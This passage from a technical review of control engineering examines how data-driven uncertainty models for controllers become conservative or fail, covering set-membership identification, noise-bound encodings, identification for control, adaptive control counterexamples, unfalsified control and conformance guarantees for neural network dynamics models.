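- The probability that the noise comes within a small distance of its limit is at least proportional to that distance. Uniform noise meets this condition, but no noise does if the engineer overstates the limit.
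- The states stay bounded, because the system is stable under these inputs or under a known controller.
- The functions in φ are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point.

In Musavi and colleagues' simulations of a pendulum with two unknown parameters and a drone with seven, the sets shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/T under both uniform and truncated Gaussian noise. The theorem's constants depend on how well the random inputs excite the system, and Musavi and colleagues leave a general formula for them to future work. An engineer therefore can't tell from the rate alone how many samples a particular machine will need.

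The assumption about real-analytic functions matters because such a function can't be exactly zero throughout one region and non-zero elsewhere. Musavi and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using the system

x⁺ = a f(x − 4) + bu + w,

where f(z) is zero for z ≤ 0 and exp(−1/z²) for positive z. This function is perfectly smooth but not analytic. The input lies between −2 and 2 and the noise between −1 and 1, and the true values of a and b are both 1. If the state starts at zero, it never exceeds 3, so f is always zero and a never affects a measurement. The feasible set shrinks around b, but no amount of data from this experiment says anything about a. A later controller that pushes the state beyond 4 would meet dynamics that the record says nothing about.

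An engineer who can choose the inputs can do better than picking them at random. Karimshoushtari and Novara (2020), in *Design of experiments for nonlinear system identification*, start from the upper and lower limits that Milanese and Novara's method places on an unknown function. Their algorithm finds the regions where these limits are furthest apart, steers the system there and takes measurements. They state that a finite experiment can reduce the worst-case error to any chosen level above the measurement error. The guarantee relies on bounds on the noise and on the function's slope. Their procedures for estimating these bounds give the true values only in the limit, as the data fill the whole region and the noise takes every value within its range.

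### Where the precision goes

Some conservatism comes from the form of the uncertainty model or from the computation, so collecting more samples does not remove it. The table lists five common causes.

| Cause | Example of what it admits | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored structure | A flat weight for two neglected lags admits a plant that responds in the wrong direction | A weight that varies with frequency, or a parameter in place of Δ | Knowledge of the source of the error |
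| One large Δ in place of several small ones | Five parts in series, each within 10% of its nominal gain, have a total gain of at least 0.59, but a single Δ that covers them all admits 0.39 | A separate block for each part | Computing μ, usually only between bounds |
| Perturbations that may vary in time | A stiffness that jumps at the worst moments | A limit on the rate of change | Evidence for the limit, and a larger computation |
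| An inflated noise bound | Any parameter that the extra noise would explain | Repeated experiments to measure the noise | Usually a statistical assumption |
| A simpler shape around the exact set | Parameters that the data had ruled out | More faces, or faces in the directions that affect the controller | More computation, or knowing these directions in advance |

A worst-case guarantee can be needlessly conservative if it lets an unknown constant vary over time. Suppose a weight on a spring obeys x″ = −kx − 0.1x′, where k is a constant between 0.8 and 1.2. The swings die out for every such k. But if k can change at any time, and is 1.2 whenever the weight moves towards the centre and 0.8 whenever it moves away, each half swing ends about 4.5% further out than it began, so the swings grow without limit. If k is in fact constant, an engineer who guards against this variation adds damping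 or control effort that the spring doesn't need for stability.

Ignoring structure can also loosen the bounds of models that assume only a limit on slope. Suppose a function is flat except for one short ramp that rises by 1 over a distance of 0.1. Its steepest slope is 10, so a method with a single slope limit puts a cone of slope 10 around every measurement. Karimshoushtari and Novara instead give each measured point its own limit, the slope of the steepest straight line from that point to any other point on the function. For a measurement at a distance of 2 from the foot of the ramp, this limit is 1/2.1, or about 0.48, which makes the bounds in the flat region much tighter. The engineer still has to estimate these limits from data, with the same risk of setting them too low.

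### Several encodings of one noise bound

A method can also inflate a noise bound when encoding it. In the earlier example, a sensor measured a constant θ 100 times, with uniform noise of at most 0.1. Using that bound directly gave an interval with an expected half-width of about 0.002.

Many recent methods for designing controllers from data use an energy bound instead, which limits the sum of the squared noise values. *Data-driven control via Petersen's lemma* (2021) notes that this constrains the whole noise sequence, whereas a pointwise bound constrains each value. If all that the engineer knows is the pointwise bound, the corresponding energy bound is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so

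(y₁ − θ)² + … + (y₁₀₀ − θ)² ≤ 1.

The left-hand side equals 100 times the variance of the measurements plus 100(θ − ȳ)², where ȳ is their average. Uniform noise within ±0.1 has a variance of about 0.0033, so (θ − ȳ)² ≤ 0.01 − 0.0033. The half-width is therefore about 0.082, about 40 times that of the pointwise set. The half-width doesn't shrink with more data, because the limit on the sum grows as fast as the sum does.

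The energy set is this large because it allows noise that exceeds the original bound. For example, it includes a θ that is 0.08 too low, even though that θ would require some noise values of about 0.18.

Two other encodings lie between these extremes. An engineer who knows that the noise is uniform can set the energy limit just above the usual energy of such noise. Alternatively, the engineer can weight the squared errors before adding them, since any non-negative weights give a valid inequality. Here the best choice puts all the weight on the largest and smallest measurements. The table gives typical half-widths. For the uniform case, the energy limit is two standard deviations above the average.

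| Encoding | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Each noise value within 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Weighted sum of squares, best weights | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Energy limit for uniform noise | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Energy limit converted from 0.1 per sample | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The energy limit for uniform noise holds only with high probability, while the other three are certain if the noise bound is true.

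Engineers accept the loss because an energy bound makes computation easier. With an energy bound, the feasible set for a linear model is usually a single ellipsoid, whose description stays the same length as the record grows. *Learning controllers for performance through LMI regions* (2021) writes the feasible set under a pointwise bound as the intersection of one set per measurement. In the cart example, adding up the three squared errors gives the same ellipse as Fogel and Huang's method.

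*Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors* (2024) gives a design condition for each kind of bound. Both are linear matrix inequalities, which are convex conditions that computers solve reliably. The condition for the energy bound has a solution exactly when some controller stabilises every system in the set with one Lyapunov function shared by all of them (a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory and so proves stability). The method is therefore exact for that set, but the set may be much too large. The paper's numerical examples include a warning about energy bounds converted from pointwise ones.

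The conversion also appears in recent work on neural networks. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train one network as a controller and another as a Lyapunov function, then use a solver to check the stability condition for every system in an uncertainty set. The model's dynamics are an unknown matrix times a list of known functions. In their test on an inverted pendulum, they use 50 samples in which the error in each measured rate of change is at most 0.01. They convert this into a bound on the matrix of all the errors,

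Δ = √(nT) × 0.01,

where n = 2 is the number of state variables and T the number of samples. The bound is 0.1 for 50 samples and 0.45 for 1,000.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that more samples make their conditions harder to satisfy. They could certify stability with up to 1,000 samples, but as samples accumulated, a separate local analysis proved convergence in a smaller region around the upright position.

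The set of systems doesn't necessarily grow with Δ. The error in the estimated matrix is at most Δ divided by a measure of the size of the data. If later samples vary as much as earlier ones, that measure grows in proportion to √T, as Δ does, so the set stays about the same size when it should shrink. For the sensor that measures a constant, the same formula gives the average plus or minus 0.1 for any number of samples.

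Repeating an experiment can recover some of the precision lost to a worst-case bound. *Learning Controllers from Data via Approximate Nonlinearity Cancellation* (2022) repeats an experiment 100 times with the same inputs and averages the results. The bound on the noise matrix drops from the worst-case value of 0.0548 to 0.0348, and the region that the state provably never leaves becomes much larger. But the tighter bound holds only in probability and relies on the noise differing from one repetition to the next.

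### The smallest model that explains the data

All of these causes make an uncertainty model larger than it has to be. The opposite extreme is to choose the smallest uncertainty model that the data don't contradict. *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* (Waszak and Andrisani, 1999) develops a method for doing this. It builds on earlier work by Lim and Giesy, who scaled the whole uncertainty by a single factor. Waszak and Andrisani give each block of Δ its own weight and search numerically, at each frequency, for the smallest weights that let the model reproduce the record exactly.

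The smallest model has no margin for errors that do not appear in the recorded data. Suppose the engineer runs 200 tests under the same conditions, and the model's errors are independent draws from one distribution. The largest error is as likely to occur in the second 100 tests as in the first, so a bound equal to the largest error in the first 100 has an even chance of failing in the next 100. Failure is probably more likely if the later tests use larger or faster inputs.

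The smallest model can also put the error in the wrong term. Waszak and Andrisani simulate two masses connected to each other and to fixed supports by springs and dampers. The true system has a slow vibration and a fast one. Their nominal model omits the fast vibration, and its values for the slow vibration's decay rate and frequency are each off by 0.1. The uncertainty model has a parameter error for each of these two values and an additive Δ for the remaining error. The simulation has no noise, so a perfect method would find a parameter error of 0.1 at every frequency.

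Near the frequency of the slow vibration, the computed parameter errors are close to 0.1. At other frequencies they are much smaller, because including a small additive Δ there reproduces the record with less total weight than the true explanation. But a parameter can't have a different error at each frequency. An engineer who tested the system only far from the slow vibration would wrongly conclude that the parameters were almost exact, including at the frequencies where they matter most.

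Waszak and Andrisani's remedy is to set the parameter errors to fixed values first, then find the smallest additive weight that accounts for the remaining mismatch. If the parameter errors are unknown, the engineer can try a range of values and choose the one that leaves the least mismatch for the additive Δ. In their simulation this gives 0.1, the true value. The simulation is an easy case because it has no noise and the uncertainty model has the right structure. If the nominal model had another defect near the slow vibration, such as unmodelled friction, the same procedure could produce a false parameter error that compensates for it.

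## How does the controller change which model errors matter?

Feedback shrinks some model errors and amplifies others, so whether an error matters depends on the controller. Write T̃ for the closed-loop response T when the true plant P̃ takes the place of the nominal plant P. With the controller C, the difference between the two is

T̃ − T = (P̃ − P)C / [(1 + P̃C)(1 + PC)].

The denominator is large where the loop responds strongly, and close to zero where the true loop is near the edge of instability.

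Suppose P = 1/(s + 1) and C is a gain of 20. The table compares two true plants that the model could represent.

| True plant | Frequency (rad/s) | Model's error, \|P̃ − P\| | Error in closed loop, \|T̃ − T\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(s − 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| P with two neglected lags of 0.1 s | 10.95 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

Without feedback, the model is useless for the plant 1/(s − 1), because after a constant push the modelled output settles while the real one grows without limit. With feedback, the model works well. The real output settles 5% above a constant command, and the modelled output settles 5% below it. For the plant with two lags, the model is accurate without feedback. After a constant push, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.15, and after three seconds they differ by about 0.01. In closed loop, however, the error is large, because the controller's gain of 20 is close to 24.2,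 the gain at which this plant's loop becomes unstable.

In *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, Gevers cites a much-studied example by Schrama to show that a controller optimal for a model can destabilise a plant very close to that model.

### Fitting the model for the loop

According to Gevers, control engineers used to identify the best model they could, build the most reliable uncertainty set around it, and only then design a controller. The performance they wanted played no part in the first two steps. This approach typically needed a very accurate and therefore complex model, and it produced unnecessarily complex controllers. Research in the 1990s on identification for control changed this, and engineers now choose the experiment, the model and the uncertainty set with the intended controller in mind. The model can then be simple, provided that its errors lie where the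 control loop tolerates them.

The reasoning starts from the triangle inequality. If J measures how badly a loop performs, by the size of its weighted closed-loop response, then

J(true loop) ≤ J(modelled loop) + weighted size of (T̃ − T).

A good model for control makes the last term small, but that term depends on the controller, which the engineer has yet to design from the model. Engineers usually handle this by alternating between fitting a model and designing a controller. They run the current controller on the real machine, fit the model that makes the last term smallest, design a new controller from that model, and repeat. According to Gevers, industry adopted these schemes quickly because process engineers prefer collecting data in normal operation to running special experiments.

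The alternation may not converge, and it can end in instability. The engineer fitted the model with the old controller in the loop, and the inequality says nothing about the model's error under the new one. Gevers's remedy is to limit how far the controller moves at each step. The limit depends on the stability margin b of the running loop, a number between 0 and 1 that falls towards 0 as the loop approaches instability. The new controller certainly stabilises the true plant if

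δ(new controller, old controller) < b(true plant, old controller),

where δ is a distance between controllers, also between 0 and 1, that Glenn Vinnicombe introduced. For two constant gains c₁ and c₂, it equals |c₁ − c₂|/√((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)).

For the plant with two lags, this condition allows the engineer to raise the gain from 10 to about 16, but from 20 only to about 22. The permitted steps shrink as the gain approaches its limit. The condition requires no model of the plant, but it requires the margin of the real loop, which the engineer has to estimate from measurements and reduce by a safety factor.

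### Modelling the residuals

The same thinking applies to the uncertainty set. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, in *The Role of Experimental Conditions in Model Validation for Control*, build on a method by Lennart Ljung, who fits a second model to whatever the first one fails to explain. The residual is

ε = y − Pu = (P̃ − P)u + v,

where v is the noise. The engineer fits a model from u to ε, called a model error model. The fit gives an estimate of the nominal model's error and a confidence region around that estimate. Adding both to P gives an uncertainty set that contains the true plant with a chosen probability. If the set also contains P itself, Gevers and colleagues call P validated. If it doesn't, the engineer can still use the set for design.

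Unlike invalidation, this method needs no bound on the noise. It assumes instead that the noise would stay the same if the engineer changed the input, and that the second model is flexible enough to represent the true error without bias. The variance of the estimated error at a given frequency is roughly

(n/N) × (noise power)/(input power),

where n is the order of the model, N is the number of samples, and both powers refer to that frequency. If the input has only a hundredth of the power at one frequency that it has at another, the error there is ten times as uncertain. Two experiments therefore produce two different sets, and a model may pass with one and fail with the other.

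A closed-loop experiment concentrates input power at the frequencies where the loop is most sensitive to model error. Suppose a gain of 20 controls the plant with two lags, and the engineer applies a command of equal strength at every frequency. The command reaches the plant's input multiplied by C/(1 + P̃C), whose magnitude is 0.95 at zero frequency and 115 at 10.95 rad/s. The experiment therefore determines the model's error about 120 times more precisely at 10.95 rad/s, where this loop is fragile, than at zero frequency. Gevers and colleagues note that model sets from closed-loop experiments typically allow a larger choice of stabilising controllers than those from open-loop experiments.

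These calculations assume a linear plant. In *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models*, Glad, Helmersson and colleagues (2005) allow a nonlinear error and bound it by an offset plus a gain β times the size of the input. This bound typically holds only for inputs no larger than those in the validation experiment, so they require the controller to keep its output within that range. In their example, the nominal plant's output equals its input, and the bound holds for inputs between −1 and 1, so the controller saturates at those values. If the controller has to reduce slow disturbances by a factor of B, a small-gain condition requires β to be less than √(1 + 1/B²). The limit is 1.41 for B = 1 and 1.005 for B = 10, so stronger disturbance rejection requires a more accurate model.

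### Stable for the model, unstable on the plant

An adaptive controller adjusts its gains while it runs, so the errors that matter can change too. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable, assuming that the engineer knows the plant's relative degree. This is the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros, and it determines how steeply the plant's response falls at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), contains the best-known form of their counterexample.

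The controller is designed for the plant 2/(s + 1) and has to make it respond like 3/(s + 3). It computes

u = k_r r + k_y y,

where r is the command and y the measured output. With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, the match is exact. The controller has to find these values by itself. It changes each gain at a rate equal to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies, in the direction that should reduce the error. The true plant is

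2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The neglected factor settles about fifteen times faster than the part in the model. With fixed gains it would do little harm, since the loop is stable for every k_y between −17.0 and 0.5. But it raises the relative degree from 1 to 3, so the proof no longer applies. Rohrs and colleagues started every run below with k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which puts k_y well inside the stable range.

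| Command r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles into a steady oscillation, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 rad/s, the neglected dynamics bring the loop's phase shift to 180 degrees, so the correction has the wrong sign and reinforces the error. The adaptation also accumulates, and its effect at that frequency grows steadily until the loop becomes unstable. At 8 rad/s the shift is only 133 degrees, which is why, according to the 1983 report by Rohrs and colleagues, a sinusoidal command at that frequency may do no harm.

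The drift in the last two rows needs no special frequency. Take the constant disturbance of 3, with a command of zero. The tracking error is then the measured output m itself, so k_y changes at the rate −m² and can only fall. When k_y changes slowly, m is close to 3/(1 − 2k_y), and solving for k_y gives

(1 − 2k_y)³ = 2.3³ + 54t.

On this approximation, k_y reaches −17 after about 800 seconds, while m shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09, so the controller appears to improve until just before it fails. Halving the disturbance quadruples this time, which agrees with Rohrs and colleagues' remark that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance.

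Their 1983 report concluded that the algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods unless someone removed this reaction to disturbances. The journal version is milder and accepts the algorithms where a known stable controller can take over.

### Richer commands, slower adaptation, bounded gains

In a commentary printed directly after the paper, Karl Johan Åström traces the drift to the command. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In the example, the output matches a constant command at every point on the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y, so a disturbance can push the gains along it. Parallel strips left the cart's a and b undetermined for the same reason. A sinusoidal command determines both gains if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough. Åström's rule is "don't fit a model to bad data". If the engineer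 can't choose the command, Åström suggests monitoring it and, when it carries too little information, either adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off.

Rohrs and colleagues accept that excitation may help but call it a delicate trade-off. The sinusoids that destabilise their example meet the usual definition of sufficient excitation, so the excitation also has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Even then, the loop may tolerate extremely little model error.

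Slower adaptation is easier to analyse because the gains hardly change while the rest of the loop responds. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a criterion for this case. Slow adaptation alone doesn't stop the drift, though. With the constant disturbance, k_y still reaches −17 when adaptation runs at a tenth of the speed, but it takes about ten times as long.

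Another option is to change the adaptation law so that the gains can't leave a fixed region. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use such a law, called projection, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to obtain robustness to neglected dynamics for linear plants with measurable states. In Rohrs's example, a lower limit of −10 on k_y would stop the drift in time. But Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a plant whose neglected factor, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), is slower and less damped. With fixed gains, that loop is already unstable when k_y is below −4.4. Setting the limit therefore requires a bound on the neglected dynamics, as in robust design.

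### Adaptive control with a neural network

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) analyses an adaptive controller whose model may be a neural network. At each step, the controller refits the network to all past data by least squares, then picks the input for which the network predicts the desired output. The network's parameters have to stay in a fixed bounded region, and the proof assumes, among other things, that a suitable input always exists and that inputs can't grow while outputs stay small. The proof doesn't require excitation or convergence of the parameters to their true values.

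Li allows an unmodelled term of size at most δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where Y and U list recent outputs and inputs. The loop stays stable if δ is below some threshold δ₀. In the long run, the average squared tracking error then differs from the noise variance by at most

Cδ^(4/(d+2)),

where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. With two parameters, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% cuts this bound a hundredfold. With 10,000 parameters, it cuts the bound by only about 0.2%. This is an upper bound, so the actual tracking error may be much smaller, but for a network of ordinary size the theorem guarantees almost no benefit from a smaller δ.

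The threshold δ₀ also depends on the network. A wider or deeper network may approximate the true dynamics better, which reduces δ. But it can also make the output more sensitive to the parameters and worsen the constants in the stability conditions, which lowers δ₀. Li does not establish how large this effect is, so an engineer can't tell from the theorem whether a larger network makes the loop safer.

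An example in the same paper shows why the bounded region matters. The true system is y⁺ = u whenever |y| ≥ 0.25. The model has one parameter, θ, and makes the same prediction except when y is within 0.25 of θ. At y = θ, it predicts y⁺ = u − 2y. The output starts at 1, and the controller should bring it to zero. Suppose the fitting procedure sets θ to the present output. The model then predicts that u = 2y will bring the output to zero, so the controller applies that input, and the real output doubles. At the next step the procedure moves θ to the new output, and the output doubles again. Each of these models fits all past data exactly and is wrong only near the present output, where the controller uses it.

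### Discarding controllers instead of models

Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, dispense with the plant model. They start from a set of candidate controllers and a performance claim, and discard every controller for which past data contradict the claim, possibly before anyone has connected it. The step relies on a simple calculation. For the controller u = k(r − y), any record of u and y fits the command

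r̃ = u/k + y.

With gain k in the loop and r̃ as the command, the machine would have produced the same record, so the engineer can check whether gain k would have met the claim for that command.

Suppose we claim that, for every command, the energy of the gap r − y is at most half the command's energy. The controller runs with a gain of 0.5 and a constant command of 4. The table gives three samples and the command each candidate would have needed to produce them.

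| Sample | y | u | r̃ for k = 0.1 | r̃ for k = 0.5 | r̃ for k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Gap energy / command energy | | | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The claim for k = 0.1 is inconsistent with the record, so the engineer discards that gain without trying it. The other two gains remain, and k = 2.5 has by far the best score.

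This example uses the plant y⁺ = y + u. With a gain of 2.5, each gap is −1.5 times the previous one, so the loop is unstable. If the algorithm connects the best-scoring candidate, k = 2.5, after the third sample, the gap grows from 0.5 to 8.5 over the next eight samples before the recorded data contradict the claim for that gain. The first three samples did not reveal the instability because they were recorded with a gain of 0.5, which is too low to make the machine overshoot.

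*Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) shows that published versions of the method can switch from a stabilising controller to a destabilising one. In its example, the plant is 1/(s − 1), the command is a sine wave, and the algorithm chooses between a gain of 2, which stabilises the plant, and a gain of 0.5, which doesn't. The algorithm starts with the stabilising gain. When it may switch every 5 seconds, it connects the destabilising gain at the first opportunity and keeps it for 5 seconds. When it may switch every second, it switches four times, and the destabilising gain runs for 7 of the first 9 seconds. With a different initial state and 5 seconds between switches, the destabilising gain stays connected for 20 seconds, and the control signal exceeds 7,000.

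The method's proponents rely on a condition called cost detectability. The algorithm ranks controllers by a cost, and the condition requires that the cost of the controller the algorithm settles on stays bounded exactly when the data don't contradict the stability of that controller's loop. If the loop is unstable, the cost therefore grows until the algorithm replaces the controller. If at least one candidate stabilises the plant, the algorithm settles after finitely many switches on a controller that keeps the loop stable.

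Dehghani and colleagues used a cost that meets this condition, and the switching ended at the gain of 2 in every run they describe. The condition guarantees where the switching ends, but it doesn't limit how long a destabilising controller may run or how large the signals become in the meantime. That may be acceptable for a slow chemical process, but a drone could crash before the cost had risen enough to trigger a switch.

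### Records from a gentle controller

Data recorded under one controller have the same limitation when an engineer uses them to test an uncertainty model. If the plant with two lags runs with a gain of 1 and follows only slow commands, its data will always be consistent with the flat weight of 0.5, as they were in the slow tests. The small-gain test with that weight allows every gain k, since 0.5k/(1 + k) is always below 1, but a gain of 30 makes the plant unstable.

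Data from the new controller would show that the weight is false, but collecting them requires running that controller before any test has supported it. Gevers's cautious steps are one way to do this safely. Each new controller differs so little from the last that the margin measured under the old one is large enough to cover the change, and the engineer can measure the margin again before the next step.

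## How have these methods been adapted to neural network dynamics models?

One early use of neural networks in set-membership identification was to reduce the computation needed for the bounds. The cones around the measurements give the tightest possible limits on an unknown function, but each evaluation has to compare all the measurements, and a high-dimensional space takes many measurements to cover. In 2000, Milanese and Novara proposed an alternative that uses neural networks' ability to approximate functions, which gives somewhat wider bounds with much less computation. Their example was the Lorenz system, a chaotic system in which nearby starting points soon lead to very different states.

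A network that approximates the upper limit may fall below it in places, and the bound fails there. If the network's error never exceeds η, adding η to its output gives a valid bound that is at most 2η above the limit. But the error must stay within η throughout the region, not only at the training points.

In that work, the network only speeds up a calculation, but when the network is the dynamics model, the engineer needs a bound on its error. Milanese and Novara's residual method provides one if the engineer can supply a slope limit and a noise bound. Reachset-conformant identification instead computes the size of the uncertainties from recorded runs.

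### A parked cart and three kinds of conformance

Reachset-conformant identification starts with any nominal model, such as a trained network, and keeps its parameters fixed. The engineer adds bounded uncertainties at chosen places in the model's equations, then looks for the smallest bounds for which the reachable sets contain every measurement.

A parked cart should stay at position 0, but the first reading is 1 cm and the second is −1 cm. If the readings are exact and the cart can creep by at most c cm between readings, the reachable set runs from −c to c at the first reading and from −2c to 2c at the second. So c = 1 is enough for both sets to contain their readings.

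With c = 1, however, no single run of the model matches the record, because moving from 1 to −1 would take a creep of 2 cm in one step. The model satisfies the rule "the position never changes by more than 1 cm per step", which the real cart has already broken. Reproducing the whole record requires c = 2.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* distinguishes three relations between a model and a real system, ordered from least to most demanding.

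| Relation | What the model must do | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Its reachable set at each time contains every output the real system can have then | Claims that the output never enters an unsafe region, and other claims about reachable sets |
| Trace conformance | It can reproduce every complete sequence of outputs | Also claims about sequences, such as "after every overshoot the output returns within ten steps" |
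| Simulation conformance | It can reproduce every sequence of states and outputs together | Also claims about the internal state |

Simulation conformance requires measurements of the full state. All three relations cover everything the real system can do, but data can establish them only for the recorded runs.

According to the same paper, most methods for trace and simulation conformance divide the state space into a finite number of cells. Sadraddini and Belta instead fit a model that is linear in each of several regions, then compute boxes of disturbances that cover its deviations. Kochdumper and Bak use Koopman models, which are linear after a change of coordinates, and solve a linear program to find the smallest added disturbances that reproduce the measured trajectories.

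### ConfID step by step

The paper's own framework, ConfID, keeps the engineer's nominal model and handles all three relations with the same kind of computation. The model has the form

x⁺ = f(x, u) + e_x
y = g(x, u) + e_y,

where u includes disturbances and sensor noise as well as control inputs. The functions f and g stay fixed. They have to be twice continuously differentiable, which admits a network with smooth activation functions such as tanh but not one built from ReLU units, whose graphs have a kink. The engineer also chooses the directions in which the initial state and the inputs may deviate from their planned values. ConfID computes how far they may deviate, with one scaling factor per direction. In the paper's pendulum example there are five, for the initial angle, the initial angular velocity, the torque, a disturbance of the angle and the sensor noise.

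For each recorded run, ConfID first computes a nominal run with the planned inputs and no uncertainty. It then linearises f and g along this nominal run, so that each uncertainty has a known, proportional effect on each later output.

The requirement that the sets contain the measurements then becomes a list of linear constraints. For the cart, write w₁ and w₂ for the creep before each reading. Let the sensor have errors v₁ and v₂, each at most s. For trace conformance the constraints are

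1 = w₁ + v₁
−1 = w₁ + w₂ + v₂,

with w₁ and w₂ between −c and c, and v₁ and v₂ between −s and s. For reachset conformance, each reading may use its own value of w₁. Reachset conformance is therefore easier to satisfy but has more unknowns. For a pendulum run of ten steps there are 185 auxiliary unknowns for reachset conformance and 32 for trace conformance. For simulation conformance, ConfID cuts each run into single steps that start from the measured state, and the uncertainties in each step have to explain both the next state and the output.

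Finally, a linear program finds the scaling factors that satisfy the constraints and make the reachable output sets as small as possible. For the cart, the half-widths of the two sets are c + s and 2c + s, so the program minimises their sum, 3c + 2s. The minimum is at s = 1 and c = 0 for both reachset and trace conformance, which attributes the whole deviation to the sensor.

The two readings do not show that the error comes from the sensor. The program attributes it to the sensor only because this gives smaller sets over two steps. After 100 steps, the solution still puts the cart within 1 cm of its starting point, while c = 1 without sensor error would allow it to be a metre away. Waszak and Andrisani's smallest uncertainty model similarly assigned the error to the wrong place.

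If no choice of scaling factors satisfies the constraints, the data contradict the whole family of models. This happens to the pendulum under simulation conformance if the engineer omits the disturbance of the angle. The model then requires the angle to change by exactly the angular velocity times the step length, so any measured deviation contradicts it. With uncertainties in enough places, the program always has a solution because the scaling factors can grow without limit. The existence of a solution then does not indicate how good the nominal model is.

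The program works with the linearised model, so the nonlinear model may still fail to reach a measurement that the linearised one can. For example, the linearised model might reach a measurement of 1.20 when the nonlinear model with the same uncertainties reaches only 1.15. ConfID therefore bounds the linearisation error and adds uncertainties of that size, e_x and e_y, to the nonlinear model. These can cancel the linearisation error, so the nonlinear model can reach everything that the linearised one can.

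The paper tests this step on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has 5% more mass and rotational inertia than the model assumes. With the added uncertainties, the nonlinear model reproduced every run used for identification at every disturbance level. Without them, the models for reachset and trace conformance still reproduced about 95% of these runs, but for simulation conformance the share fell from about 90% at the smallest disturbances to 70% at the largest. The added uncertainties made the sets 7% to 30% larger.

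### How many future runs do the sets cover?

ConfID's guarantee for new runs comes from scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples. Let d be the number of scaling factors and n the number of recorded runs. At most d of the runs determine the solution, and removing any other run leaves it unchanged. Now suppose that the engineer records one more run. It falls outside the sets only if it would be among the runs that determine the solution for all n + 1. If all the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the new one is no more likely than any other to be in that group. Therefore

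expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1),

where coverage is the probability that the model conforms to a new run. For the pendulum with d = 5 and 500 runs, this gives 99.0%.

The word "expected" refers to an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky data set can give lower coverage. ConfID therefore has another bound, on the probability that the coverage is at least 1 − ε:

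confidence ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The sum is the probability of fewer than d heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For ε = 0.05 and 500 tosses, we expect 25 heads, and fewer than five is a less than one-in-a-million event. So the pendulum's coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising this to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

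With 95% coverage, up to one run in 20 can fall outside the sets. Such a run may still be safe, but a safety proof based on the sets doesn't apply to it. Unlike set-membership identification, ConfID requires no noise bound, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

Each additional scaling factor lowers the guarantee. The table shows the expected coverage, calculated with the formula, for the paper's three test systems, each with 200 runs.

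| System | Factors for reachset and trace conformance | Expected coverage, at least | Factors for simulation conformance | Expected coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (simulated) | 5 | 97.5% | 3 | 98.5% |
| Planar quadrotor (simulated) | 16 | 92.0% | 10 | 95.0% |
| KUKA industrial robot (measured) | 7 | 96.5% | 13 | 93.5% |

Using a separate factor for each of the robot's 24 inputs, disturbances and noise terms would have lowered the guarantee to 88%, so the paper's experiments tie several uncertainties to one factor. The proportions come from two recorded trajectories reserved for this.

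The guarantees held in the tests. When the paper repeated the pendulum identification 2,400 times with different data, coverage fell below the 99% confidence bound in 5 cases, fewer than the 24 that the theory permits. For reachset and trace conformance, typically only two or three runs determined the solution, rather than the five assumed in the formula, so the actual coverage was usually higher than the guarantee.

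On the pendulum and the quadrotor, the models identified for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen output sequences. The models identified for trace conformance reproduced 97% to 98% of them, and their sets were only about 1% larger on the quadrotor. The trace program was also faster, taking about 5 seconds for 200 quadrotor runs of 20 steps, compared with 98 seconds for the reachset program. For systems like these, there is little reason to choose reachset conformance. Simulation conformance required larger sets, by about 67% in each output dimension on the quadrotor.

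The paper compares ConfID with two simpler methods. The first solves the same linear program on most of the runs, then rescales all the sets by a single factor so that they cover held-out runs. The second, the residual box, skips the program and uses a box as large as the nominal model's prediction errors, rescaled in the same way. On average, both covered about as many new runs as the formula for expected coverage predicts. But for the quadrotor they had only 12 held-out runs for rescaling, so their coverage varied more between data sets. In 50 repetitions with the quadrotor's reachset program, ConfID's coverage never fell below 90%, while the first alternative's did in up to 12 repetitions and the residual box's in up to 16. The residual box also gave sets about 30% larger on the quadrotor.

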